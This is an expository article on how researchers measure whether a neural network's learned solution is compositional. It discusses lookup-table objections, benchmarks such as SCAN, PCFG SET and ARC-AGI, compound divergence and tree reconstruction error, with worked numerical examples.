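# Measuring how compositional a learned solution is

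## What would make a learned solution compositional, and why is the degree hard to measure?

A whole is compositional if it depends in a regular way on its parts and on how they fit together. The idea comes from the study of language, where the principle of compositionality is that the meaning of a complex phrase is a function of the meanings of its parts and of how the phrase combines them. Linguists use it to explain how people understand sentences that are new to them. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, find precedents for the principle in Gottlob Frege's work in the 1880s and credit its modern form to Richard Montague, who saw no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians.

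An artificial neural network may solve a task by combining reusable parts, or it may reach the same answers in some other way. Researchers want to measure which it does, and to what degree.

The phrases "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square" are compositional. Their parts are the words "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and the rule of combination is that the colour comes before the shape. Someone who knows the four words and the rule understands all four phrases, and learning the word "green" lets them understand two more. With ten colours and ten shapes, twenty words are enough to describe a hundred objects.

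A neural network consists of simple units with weighted links between them. Each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activity of the units that feed into it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network produces suitable outputs for its inputs (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*). The network's learned solution is the computation it uses after training. No programmer wrote this computation, and it can't be identified from the outputs alone, because two networks can produce identical outputs in different ways.

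The network produces a representation of each input before it produces an output. The representation is usually a vector, a list of numbers giving the activity of each unit in one layer, but in some experiments it is a string of symbols.

An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data. An experimenter might train a network on red circles, red squares and blue circles, then test it on blue squares, which are a new combination of familiar parts. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong et al., 2024) gives the example of a vision model that has seen cows and beaches only separately and must then process a cow on a beach. Correct behaviour on such combinations is called compositional generalisation.

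### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

People use the word "compositional" to describe a network's behaviour, its representation or its mechanism. The behaviour is compositional if the network handles new combinations correctly. The representation is compositional if it is built from reusable parts, so that whatever stands for "blue" in the blue circle also stands for "blue" in the blue square. The mechanism is compositional if separate components compute subroutines, such as working out the colour and the shape, and the network then combines their results.

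Nefdt and Potts report a similar division for human language. People may actually carry out the computations of a compositional analysis, the structure may merely admit such an analysis, or only the input and output may look compositional. For example, a grammarian can break "better late than never" into parts, but most speakers probably produce it as a memorised block.

A network can give the right answers without a compositional representation. Suppose all four objects were in the training data and the network stored an arbitrary code and a name for each. Its answers would match those of a network that combines colour and shape. An experimenter who controls the training data can rule this out by leaving out the blue square. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that testers can't see what was in the training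 data of large pretrained models, so a supposedly new combination may be an old one. Shortcuts can also produce correct answers. Vegner and colleagues cite experiments in which animals saw a pair of items and had to choose another pair with the same relation (two red shapes go with two blue shapes, not with a red and a blue). Some animals succeeded by responding to the amount of variety in the display, without reasoning about relations.

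Conversely, a network can represent its inputs compositionally and still fail on new combinations. For example, it might represent the red circle as (0, 0), the red square as (0, 1), the blue circle as (1, 0) and the blue square as (1, 1), so that the first number carries colour and the second carries shape. But if every blue thing in training was a circle, the final stage of the network can learn to answer "blue circle" whenever the first number is 1, and so get the blue square wrong. Vegner and colleagues describe a real instance, a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and others on a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The experimenters could decode the task's hidden variables from the network's activity, but the network did not use them on out-of-distribution inputs and failed. It succeeded only after they added another network that took the decoded variables as input.

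Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compare evidence from internal representations with evidence from behavior in twelve open language models from four families, all older than the current generation. One of their tests asks whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested. A linear readout, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the values in a representation, recovered the right answer from the models' internal vectors at better than chance. The models' answers were erratic. On a scale from 0 to 100, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 78.0, and the version tuned to follow instructions scored 18.0. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode compositional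 information that their answers do not reliably reflect.

That may be right, but three models score exactly 78.49 on this test, and five score exactly 33.33 on another. A model gets 33.33 on an evenly balanced yes-or-no test if it gives the same answer every time. So some of the swings in score may reflect changes in a model's default answer and have little to do with composition. A successful readout also shows only that the information is present, and Dhar and colleagues say that it does not settle whether the model uses it.

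A solution can also be compositional in its mechanism but not its representation, or the reverse. A single undivided block of weights might produce the tidy codes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), in which case an experimenter could not disable one component to lose colour and keep shape. Or two separate components might work out colour and shape, and a later layer might scramble their outputs into an arbitrary code, so that anyone who examined only that layer would find no parts.

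### What researchers in the field accept

McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, proposed a definition of compositional behaviour and then asked researchers in the field about it. Under this definition, if a model with compositional behaviour produces correct outputs for what people conceive of as the parts of an input, whether in isolation or in other combinations, it also produces a correct output for the whole. The definition doesn't consider the model's internals, and the whole need not be new to the model. Their examples go beyond meaning. For example, a model that knows a route from X to Y and a route from Y to Z should know one from X to Z.

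McCurdy and colleagues collected the names of 574 researchers from 246 publications, and with later additions their invitation reached about 546 people in November and December 2022. Of these, 79 completed the survey. The level of agreement surprised McCurdy and colleagues. Among respondents, 81% accepted the definition, 88% held that current models did not yet show enough compositional behaviour, and 81% doubted that scale alone would fix this. Respondents split almost evenly on whether existing behavioural tests can establish that a model is capable of compositional behaviour, with 53% thinking they can. They also split on remedies, with 43% expecting changes to data, prompts or training tasks to be enough and 40% thinking that models would need explicit symbolic computation.

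The survey's opinions about models are now out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the month the survey opened, and although McCurdy and colleagues let respondents revise their answers in the summer of 2023, only 15 replied, ten of whom had not changed their minds. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, a 2025 paper, has five authors, four of whom are named among the respondents. It states that a gap to human behaviour remains but is "smaller than ever before", and it lists scale among the reasons the gap has narrowed. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also from 2025, takes a less favourable view in its subtitle, "Still No Human-like Systematic Compositionality in Neural Networks". Its title refers to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone able to understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that this requires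 structured mental representations.

The disagreement about measurement is less dated. Several respondents said that a model that passed a test by memorising would be of no interest, because nobody would expect it to succeed on other data. Vegner and colleagues make the same objection to the definition itself, because one cannot tell recombination from recall without knowing which parts appeared in the training data and in which contexts. Looking inside the model is the obvious remedy, but 74% of the respondents said that evaluation does not require interpretable representations, and 82% said that the existing methods for analysing representations were not good enough to identify the mechanisms.

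### Four codes for four objects

Suppose we look inside a network and want to score how compositional its representations are. In this example, each representation is a single number, to keep the arithmetic short. The table shows four codes that a network might have learned.

| Object | Regular | One exception | Constant | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| red square | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
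| blue circle | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| blue square | 11 | 15 | 5 | 9 |

The regular code adds a colour number (red is 0, blue is 10) to a shape number (circle is 0, square is 1). Addition is the composition function, the rule that turns the representations of the parts into the representation of the whole. We can check whether any code has this form by comparing two totals. The codes for the red circle and the blue square must add up to the same total as the codes for the red square and the blue circle, because both pairs contain each colour and each shape once. For the regular code, both totals are 11.

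Even this check assumes that colour and shape are the right parts, and the principle of compositionality doesn't specify what the parts are. Nefdt and Potts note that a linguist may treat "sleeps" as a single unit or as "sleep" plus present tense. If every division counted, every network would qualify, because, as McCurdy and colleagues observe, the activity a vector directly produces in the next layer is the sum of what its left and right halves produce. A network may also use parts that people would not think of. Suppose it represents four objects with two numbers, where the first stands for colour and the second is 0 for the red circle and the blue square and 1 for the red square and the blue circle. These numbers identify the objects as well as colour and shape do, and both are reusable. But no linear readout can recover shape from them, so an experimenter looking for the part that means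 "square" would report that the representation was not compositional.

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, assumes that the experimenter already knows how each input breaks down into parts. He scores a representation by its tree reconstruction error, which measures how closely the best-fitting parts can rebuild it. Elmoznino and colleagues instead infer the parts from the shortest description of the representation.

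Compositionality also comes in degrees. In the human ratings that Andreas uses, people score "graduate student" high and "gravy train" low on a scale from 0 to 5. Some phrases lie in between. "Pull strings" is an idiom, yet Nefdt and Potts point to "pull legal strings", where "legal" modifies the meaning in a fairly regular way, suggesting that the idiom's parts carry some meaning of their own. A useful score must account for such intermediate cases, which the strict definition can't do because it is all or nothing.

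It is not obvious how much room there is. In the second code of the table, three objects follow the regular pattern and the blue square is 4 too high. The colour and shape numbers that best fit all four values, by smallest total squared error, give sums of −1, 2, 11 and 14, each of which misses its target by exactly 1. The fit therefore shows a slight irregularity in every object instead of one exception in an otherwise regular code. With only four objects, it cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

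The constant code causes a different problem. Every object gets the number 5, so setting all four parts to 2.5 rebuilds the code without error. If a score measures only how well the parts rebuild the whole, a representation that does not distinguish a red circle from a blue square can therefore get the best possible score. When Andreas trained pairs of networks to communicate, many of the codes with low error came from trivial strategies, such as sending the same message whatever the sender had observed. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that a compositional representation must also be expressive, meaning that it takes a lot of information to specify. Reporting the network's success at its task alongside the score is a simpler safeguard.

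### The lookup table

The last code in the table is arbitrary. It fails the addition check badly, since 7 + 9 is 16 but 2 + 4 is 6. We would like to say it is not compositional.

But nothing in the principle requires addition. The meaning of the whole must be some function of the parts, and a function can be any list that pairs each input with one output. So let red be 1, blue be 2, circle be 3 and square be 4, and define a composition function G by four entries:

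- G(1, 3) = 7
- G(1, 4) = 2
- G(2, 3) = 4
- G(2, 4) = 9

G rebuilds the arbitrary code perfectly, and it would do the same for any other four numbers, because one can always copy the code into the list. Andreas states the general fact in Remark 2 of the paper, which says that if no two inputs have the same breakdown into parts, some composition function brings the reconstruction error to zero. This is true because one can define the result of composing the parts of x as whatever the network produces for x.

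Two things are wrong with G as an account of the network. It saves nothing, since it needs one entry per object, or a hundred entries for ten colours and ten shapes. It also predicts nothing. If the blue square is removed from the data, G's fourth entry is blank, and any number could fill it. The hypothesis that the code is additive, by contrast, predicts from the other three objects that the blue square's value is 2 + 4 − 7 = −1. The true value is 9, so this code is not additive.

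The argument is older than the study of learned representations. Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that any assignment of meanings to the expressions of a language can be encoded as a compositional one. Write m for the original assignment of meanings and s.t for the expression s followed by t. The theorem supplies a new assignment μ with two properties:

- μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)), so that the meaning of the whole comes from applying the meaning of one part to the meaning of the other.
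- μ(s)(s) = m(s), so that the original meaning remains recoverable.

The construction replaces the meaning of each expression with a list of the results of combining it with every other expression. Zadrozny's example is "high", which means one thing in "high wall" and another in "high seas". The new meaning of "high" has one entry for walls and another for seas, which makes the idiom compositional by definition. For the coloured shapes, "red" would become the list "with circle, 7; with square, 2". The construction also works on individual letters, making the meaning of a sentence a function of the meanings of its letters.

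In Zadrozny's version, unlike Andreas's, the lookup table is inside the parts, and the composition function only applies one thing to another. A measure that restricted the composition function but let the parts contain anything would therefore still allow the table. Andreas's score prevents this by requiring each part to belong to the same space as the representations. If the parts are ordinary vectors and composition is addition, neither can contain the table.

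Zadrozny's remedy was to require the function to belong to some limited class, such as polynomials. If we read 342 as 34 followed by 2, its value is 10 × 34 + 2, and the same formula, ten times the first value plus the second, works for every numeral. If we instead read it as 3 followed by 42, its value is 100 × 3 + 42, whereas 34, read as 3 followed by 4, is 10 × 3 + 4. The multiplier now depends on how many digits follow, and Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values gives the right answer for all numerals. So if only polynomials are allowed, the first way of splitting numerals is compositional and the second is not. Requiring only that a computer could calculate the function is too weak, because a computer can produce the table too.

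Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, did not accept that the theorem shows the principle to be empty. He objected that the construction makes counterexamples vanish "for no interesting reason". In a real counterexample, two expressions have the same meaning, but replacing one with the other changes the meaning of the whole. Zadrozny's lists give the two expressions different meanings. Compositionality follows automatically if every expression has a meaning of its own, and Westerståhl shows that this can be arranged in one line by pairing each expression with its old meaning. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, replied that expressions which are interchangeable everywhere can keep a shared meaning under the construction, and that demanding more adds a constraint that is not in the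 definition.

For language, Westerståhl seems to have the stronger argument, since speakers have firm views on which expressions mean the same. But a network almost never produces exactly the same vector for two different inputs, so each input in effect has its own meaning. The condition that Westerståhl calls trivial is therefore normal for networks, and the bare principle is true of nearly any network.

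Every measure therefore has to restrict the composition function. Some measures fix its form, for instance as addition, and others fit it to the data within a narrow family. A third kind allows any function but penalizes complexity. Zadrozny anticipated this approach in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, which proposed defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle of compositionality.

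A measure for language models in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) treats a lookup table as having zero compositionality. It is based on the size of the mapping table that a program needs to reproduce a set of inputs and outputs, where the size of each entry is its number of input components plus its number of output components. Suppose the task is to name each object with a colour word and a shape word, and there are two colours and two shapes. A lookup table with one entry per object has size 4 × (2 + 2), or 16. A table with one entry per colour and one per shape has size 4 × (1 + 1), or 8. With ten colours and ten shapes, the sizes are 400 and 40, so the difference between the two tables is much clearer on large sets of combinations than on small ones.

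Any restriction on how parts may combine makes the score relative to that restriction. Suppose red is 1, blue is 3, circle is 2 and square is 5, and a network multiplies the color and shape numbers for each object. The codes are then 2 for a red circle, 5 for a red square, 6 for a blue circle and 15 for a blue square. If the network added its parts, the codes for red circle and blue square would have the same total as the codes for red square and blue circle. The totals are 17 and 11, so the codes fail the check for addition, although they are built from four reusable parts by a simple rule. A low score under addition can therefore mean either that a network has no reusable parts or that it combines them in another way.

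## What do benchmarks that require recombination show, and what do they leave open?

A lookup table has no entry for a combination missing from its data, so many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) test networks on new combinations. Benchmark designers try to keep the parts the same in training and testing and change only how the parts combine.

### Withholding combinations

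*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English with a vocabulary of 13 words. The network must turn each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means a left turn and then a jump. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which dominated machine translation at the time and read a command word by word.

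When Lake and Baroni held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. When they held out every command that needed more than 22 actions, the best score was 20.8%. In another test, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right, although Lake and Baroni suspected that people would have no trouble with "jump twice" after such training.

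The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy, probably because the networks had seen the left-turn action inside other commands, such as "walk left". But in the run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. For example, the network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

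The significance of a good score depends on how new the combinations are. Vegner and colleagues grade benchmarks by three levels of systematicity that Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner with weak systematicity can handle new combinations of familiar words if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences that contain other sentences. A learner with strong systematicity can also handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split of SCAN tests only weak systematicity, because even 2% of the commands probably include every simple command in every position. The "jump" split is meant to test strong systematicity, but *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to Vegner and colleagues, its argument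 is that simple modelling tricks are enough for a good score.

### Five tests on one task

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality Decomposed*, thought that researchers disagreed about whether networks were compositional partly because they meant different things by the word. They built a test for each of five meanings, using an artificial task called PCFG SET, whose inputs are instructions for editing strings of letters. In "echo append C, prepend B, A", for example, the innermost instruction comes first. Prepending A to B gives AB, appending AB to C gives CAB, and "echo" repeats the last letter to give CABB.

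- For systematicity, they removed from the training data every input that contained any of four pairs of functions, and tested the networks on inputs with those pairs. Each function still appeared in training in other company.
- For productivity, they trained on inputs with up to eight functions and tested on inputs with nine or more.
- For substitutivity, they gave four functions a second name and checked whether a network's output stayed the same when they swapped the names. In the easier version both names were equally common in training. In the harder version the new name appeared only in inputs with a single function.
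- For localism, they compared a network's output for a whole instruction with its output when they made it work step by step, feeding each result into the next instruction.
- For overgeneralisation, they gave four pairs of functions an exceptional meaning and watched whether a network applied the general rule to them anyway. They took such errors as evidence that the network had learned the rule.

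They ran the tests on a recurrent network, a convolutional network (a design that combines neighbouring inputs) and a transformer.

| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy on the task | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, easier version | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, harder version | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
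| Localism | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Hupkes and colleagues designed PCFG SET so that a network would need to recombine parts to do well on it. They were surprised that the transformer, whose ordinary accuracy was 0.92, scored only 0.72 on the withheld pairs. They took this as a reminder that networks can find unexpected solutions even to carefully constructed tasks.

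In the table, the substitutivity and localism scores give the share of cases in which two outputs agree, so a network can score well on them while giving the same wrong answer twice. The overgeneralisation score is the highest rate, at any point in training, at which a network gave the rule's answer to an exception. It depends on how rare the exceptions are, and networks hardly overgeneralised once exceptions made up 0.5% of a function's occurrences.

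I would also hesitate over the localism row.

The step-by-step version can require a network to apply a function to a string of more than five letters, which never happens in the original data. The most common mistakes involved such strings, so part of the low score may reflect trouble with length.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

Lake and Baroni chose by hand which combinations to withhold. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a numerical measure of how much the combinations in a test set differ from those in the training set. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In their view, a good split has nearly the same distribution of atoms in the training and test sets but very different distributions of compounds.

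They compare two distributions with the Chernoff coefficient. If p is the share of item k in the training set and q is its share in the test set, the coefficient is the sum over all items of p^α × q^(1−α). It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. The two divergences are:

- compound divergence = 1 − the coefficient for compounds, with α = 0.1
- atom divergence = 1 − the coefficient for atoms, with α = 0.5

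For the four coloured shapes, we count each two-word phrase as one compound. (The real method also counts larger and smaller combinations, weighted to prevent double counting.) In every row of this table, half the objects on each side are red and half are circles, so the atom divergence is 0.

| Training set | Test set | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of each object | 25% of each object | 0 |
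| 40% red circles, 40% blue squares, 10% red squares, 10% blue circles | 10% red circles, 10% blue squares, 40% red squares, 40% blue circles | 0.07 |
| 50% red circles, 50% blue squares | 25% of each object | 0.46 |
| 50% red circles, 50% blue squares | 50% red squares, 50% blue circles | 1 |

In the third row, red circles contribute 0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9, or about 0.268, and blue squares contribute the same. The other two objects contribute nothing because they never occur in training. The coefficient is therefore 0.536 and the divergence is 0.464. In the second row the proportions are reversed, yet the divergence is only 0.07 because every test object appears in training. With an α of 0.5, it would be 0.20. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they thought whether a compound appears in training matters more than how often it appears.

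The condition on atoms can rule out even a simple test of recombination. Suppose the training set consists of one red circle, one red square and one blue circle, and the test set is a blue square. The compound divergence is 1, but the atom divergence is 0.42, and Keysers and colleagues allow at most 0.02. Blue things and squares are rarer in training than in the test, so a network might fail for that reason alone.

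Compound divergence describes how hard a split is likely to be. Its formula doesn't include the network, so the value is the same for every network tested on that split. A high value also doesn't guarantee that the test is fair. In the last row of the table, for example, a learner who sees only red circles and blue squares can't tell whether "red" names a colour or a shape.

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which networks had to translate into database queries. One of the simpler questions is whether a certain person's spouse produced a certain film. They tested a recurrent network and two kinds of transformer. After training on about 96,000 questions, the three scored between 97.4% and 98.5% on a random split, and between 14.9% and 18.9% on splits with a compound divergence of about 0.7. Van Zee (2020), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*,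 a summary of the work for Google's research blog, gives this as the highest divergence they could reach. Their hardest splits of SCAN lowered the same three designs' scores from almost 100% to between 1.1% and 6.1%.

Compound divergence also predicted accuracy well across splits of intermediate difficulty. It explained between 81% and 88% of the variation in accuracy on the film questions, while differences in length explained between 11% and 22%. But divergence doesn't fully account for difficulty, since accuracy was lower than it would suggest on a split that put the longest queries in the test set.

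### From early failures to ARC-AGI-2

These older results come from small networks that the experimenters trained from scratch. Dhar and colleagues point out that the same splits can't be used on a modern language model, which has probably seen similar material already. A more current test is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025) designed the puzzles to require combinations of known rules, and to the best of their knowledge, every puzzle is new. A solver may have to apply several rules at once or in sequence, or use a symbol whose meaning the puzzle defines.

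OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By March 2026 the best score was 54.2%, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), which describes compositional reasoning as the hardest category in the ARC puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Offline systems have improved just as fast. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system won that year's contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

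Scores like these make it hard to maintain that neural systems can't combine rules in new ways, since nobody can score over 90% on unpublished puzzles by recalling the answers. It is less clear what they show about a learned solution. Faisal attributes the gains in the contest to symbolic reasoning and to adaptation during the test, so some of the combining may happen in the program around the network or in what the network learns during the test. Vegner and colleagues also complained that there is no systematic description of how the makers of the original ARC puzzles constructed them, which makes it impossible to judge objectively how new the combinations are.

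### Failure with the parts in place

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) gives an example of a system that has the right parts and still gets the answer wrong. The system is a Bayesian network, a model that assigns probabilities to linked variables. It represents colour and shape separately, but it can classify a blue circle as red if it assigns a low prior probability to blue and a high one to red.

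Suppose, for example, that the system expects 95% of objects to be red and 5% to be blue. It gets a blurred view of a blue circle, and a blue object is five times as likely as a red one to produce that view. The weight for blue is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and the weight for red is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The probability of blue is 0.25 / 1.20, or 21%, so the system answers "red circle". If it had expected the two colours equally often, the probability of blue would have been 83%. The system has the same separate variables for colour and shape in both cases, and only its expectations differ.

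A task's setup can also hide an ability. Vegner and colleagues give the example of COGS, a benchmark in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. A later version, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed the numbering of variables without changing the formulas' meaning. The same models then did much better on sentences with new structures.

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC-AGI-2, consists of puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as a game went on. In one game, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the two settings.

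Testers can rule out some explanations for a failure by first checking that the model can handle each part on its own. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong as a whole, among those whose separate steps it can answer. But this check doesn't show whether the failure comes from the representation or from a later stage that fails to use it.

### Success without the expected parts

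Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, looked for the opposite case, a network that generalises perfectly without having learned the parts. Their tasks use pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each with one red or blue object on a black canvas. A network receives a picture and a signal for one of two actions, and must produce the resulting picture. In the Translate task, the actions move the object six pixels left or six pixels up. In the Rotate task, they turn it by 90 or 180 degrees. The object's size, its position and the size of the canvas vary at random.

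Shape, colour and action have two possible values each, which makes eight combinations. Four of them are in the training data. For Translate, these are:

- a red square moving up
- a blue square moving up
- a red cross moving up
- a red square moving left

The test at distance 0 uses new pictures of these four combinations. The test at distance 1 uses combinations that differ from the nearest training combination in one respect, such as a blue cross moving up. Only a blue cross moving left is at distance 2. The training data include blue things, crosses and leftward moves, but never any two of them together.

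Dimitriadis and Samothrakis compared six architectures of similar size (4.4 to 6.2 million parameters). The three standard ones were a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers), a convolutional network and a transformer. The fourth was an object-centric network, which divides a picture into slots meant to hold one object each and infers the action from two example pairs. They designed the other two, which build the output by copying pixels from the input. The last layer of each specifies which input pixel each output pixel comes from, so an experimenter can see what the network has moved and where.

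Of the two copying networks, the axial pointer network copies each output pixel from its own source, while the axial pointer linear network can only rearrange whole rows and columns. This restriction suits Translate but not Rotate. In Translate, shifting every column six places to the left moves the object correctly whatever its shape and colour.

An answer counted as correct only if every pixel was right. All six networks did well on Translate at distance 0, although the object-centric one got only about three-quarters of the answers right. At distance 1, the transformer got about 40% right, the convolutional network and the perceptron at most 10%, and the object-centric network 1.3%. None of these four produced any correct pictures at distance 2. The axial pointer network levelled off at about 80% on Translate and did slightly worse at distance 2 than at distance 1. The row-and-column version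 scored 100% at both distances. No network generalised meaningfully on Rotate, though both copying networks solved part of the distance 1 test.

The last layer of the row-and-column network shows that the network moves entire rows and columns, including the black canvas, without treating the object separately. Its Translate scores alone would suggest that it had learned to combine objects with actions.

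Dimitriadis and Samothrakis measure this with a displacement metric, calculated separately for object pixels and canvas pixels. For each pixel, they take the distance between where the network moved it and where it should have gone. The network should find the object and move only that, so canvas pixels should stay in place. They square these distances, average them, and divide by the corresponding average for a random shuffle of all the pixels. Suppose the average for a random shuffle is 72, and a network correctly moves the object six pixels left but also moves the whole canvas six pixels left. Its score is 0 / 72 = 0 for object pixels and 6² / 72 = 0.5 for canvas pixels.

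The measured scores resemble this example. In most conditions the copying networks moved the object pixels about as they should, with the main exception being the axial pointer network on Rotate. But their scores for canvas pixels were mostly around half of the random baseline. To check that the kind of solution they had in mind would score near zero, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis wrote a program by hand that finds the object and applies the action to it. It scored 0 for canvas pixels everywhere and at most 0.005 for object pixels.

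The metric assumes that the right parts are an object and an action on that object. Since the canvas is uniformly black, moving it along with the object doesn't change the output, so training does not penalize a network for moving it. "Move everything six pixels left" is also a reusable rule that works for any colour and shape, so one could call the row-and-column solution compositional with different parts. The experiment shows that a perfect score did not establish that the network used the parts the experimenters had in mind. It is weaker evidence that the network had no reusable parts. The designers built in the bias towards whole rows and columns to make Translate easy.

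The other networks' failures are ambiguous in the way that Lepori and colleagues describe. Three of the four training combinations are red, three are squares and three move up, while the test at distance 2 uses only the rarer value of each. If colour, shape and action are the atoms, the atom divergence is 0.5, far above the limit that Keysers and colleagues set. The imbalance affected the object-centric network, which got 532 upward moves right but only 247 leftward ones. Nearly all the convolutional network's errors on Translate at distance 1 showed the correct object in the wrong place, which earns no credit under a metric that requires every pixel to be right.

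### Separate evidence for behaviour and representation

Even when a test of systematic behaviour rules out shortcuts, Vegner and colleagues want researchers to look inside the network and check separately whether its representations are systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory implies that a network that passes such a test has systematic representations, and a network that passed without them would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. A network that fails may still have systematic representations, just as a young child may know that hidden objects still exist but be too distracted to show it.

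Dhar and colleagues gave their twelve language models two tests besides the one about dropping an adjective from a sentence. The first tests whether an adjective still applies when the noun is replaced with a wider category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The models scored between 33.33 and 42.67 out of 100. The second uses compounds that contain a misleading noun, such as "turncoat", which is not a kind of coat the way a trenchcoat is. Scores ranged from 45.19 to 95.56, and larger models often did worse. LLaMA-2, for example, scored 66.67 with 7 billion parameters and 45.93 with 13 billion.

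The internal evidence was again more consistent than the answers, with similar patterns in small, large and instruction-tuned versions. For the coat test, however, Dhar and colleagues measured the similarity between word vectors. "Coat" and "trenchcoat" might have similar vectors simply because people write about both garments in similar contexts, which would require no composition. The internal evidence can therefore be as open to shortcuts as the behaviour.

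### Is behaviour enough?

Someone who only wants to use a system might reply that if it behaves correctly on a wide enough range of new tasks, it will be useful whether or not it has the parts a researcher expected. Lepori and colleagues, whose own method looks for separate subnetworks, agree that tests of generalisation are important for understanding how models will behave in practice.

The reply has force because a difference in mechanism that matters in use should show up in some task. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Vafa and others, who trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, yet its internal map contained roads that do not exist. When the experimenters forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes. A tester could similarly expose the row-and-column network by adding a second object in the same columns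 as the first and requiring the second object to stay in place.

But the tester has to think of the detour or the second object, and knowing the mechanism makes that much easier. Vegner and colleagues argue that knowing the mechanism also lets researchers predict how a model will do on tasks they have not tried. It is also unclear when a range of tasks is wide enough. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sun and others in which benchmarks that supposedly measured the same ability ranked the same modelling approaches differently. On the random split of SCAN, the best recurrent network got 99.8% of roughly 4,000 new commands right, but networks of the same kind could not work out "jump twice".

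## If the parts are known, how well can a representation be rebuilt from them?

Researchers also examine a network's representations directly, because correct answers on new combinations don't show which parts it uses. Andreas's tree reconstruction error (TRE) scores representations when the experimenter already knows the parts of each input. A lower error means a more compositional representation.

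### How to calculate the error

The calculation has four steps:

1. Label each input with its parts and how they fit together. A blue square gets the label (blue, square), and a picture of two objects might get ((red, circle), (blue, square)). Nested labels like this form a tree, hence the name.
2. Choose a composition function, such as addition, and a way of measuring the distance between two representations.
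3. Give each part a vector, combine the vectors according to the labels, and adjust them all until the total distance between the rebuilt representations and the network's own is as small as possible.
4. Average the remaining distance over all inputs.

Suppose a network represents four objects with two numbers each. We rebuild each representation by adding its parts and measure the error by squared distance. The table's second column shows a regular code. In the third column, the blue square has moved from (4, 3) to (4, 5).

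| Object | Regular code | Altered code | Best reconstruction of the altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| red square | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3.5) |
| blue circle | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1.5) |
| blue square | (4, 3) | (4, 5) | (4, 4.5) |

The parts red = (0, 0), blue = (3, 0), circle = (1, 1) and square = (1, 3) rebuild the regular code exactly, so its error is 0. No parts can rebuild the altered code exactly. The best fit is off by 0.5 in the second number of every object, so the error is 0.5² = 0.25.

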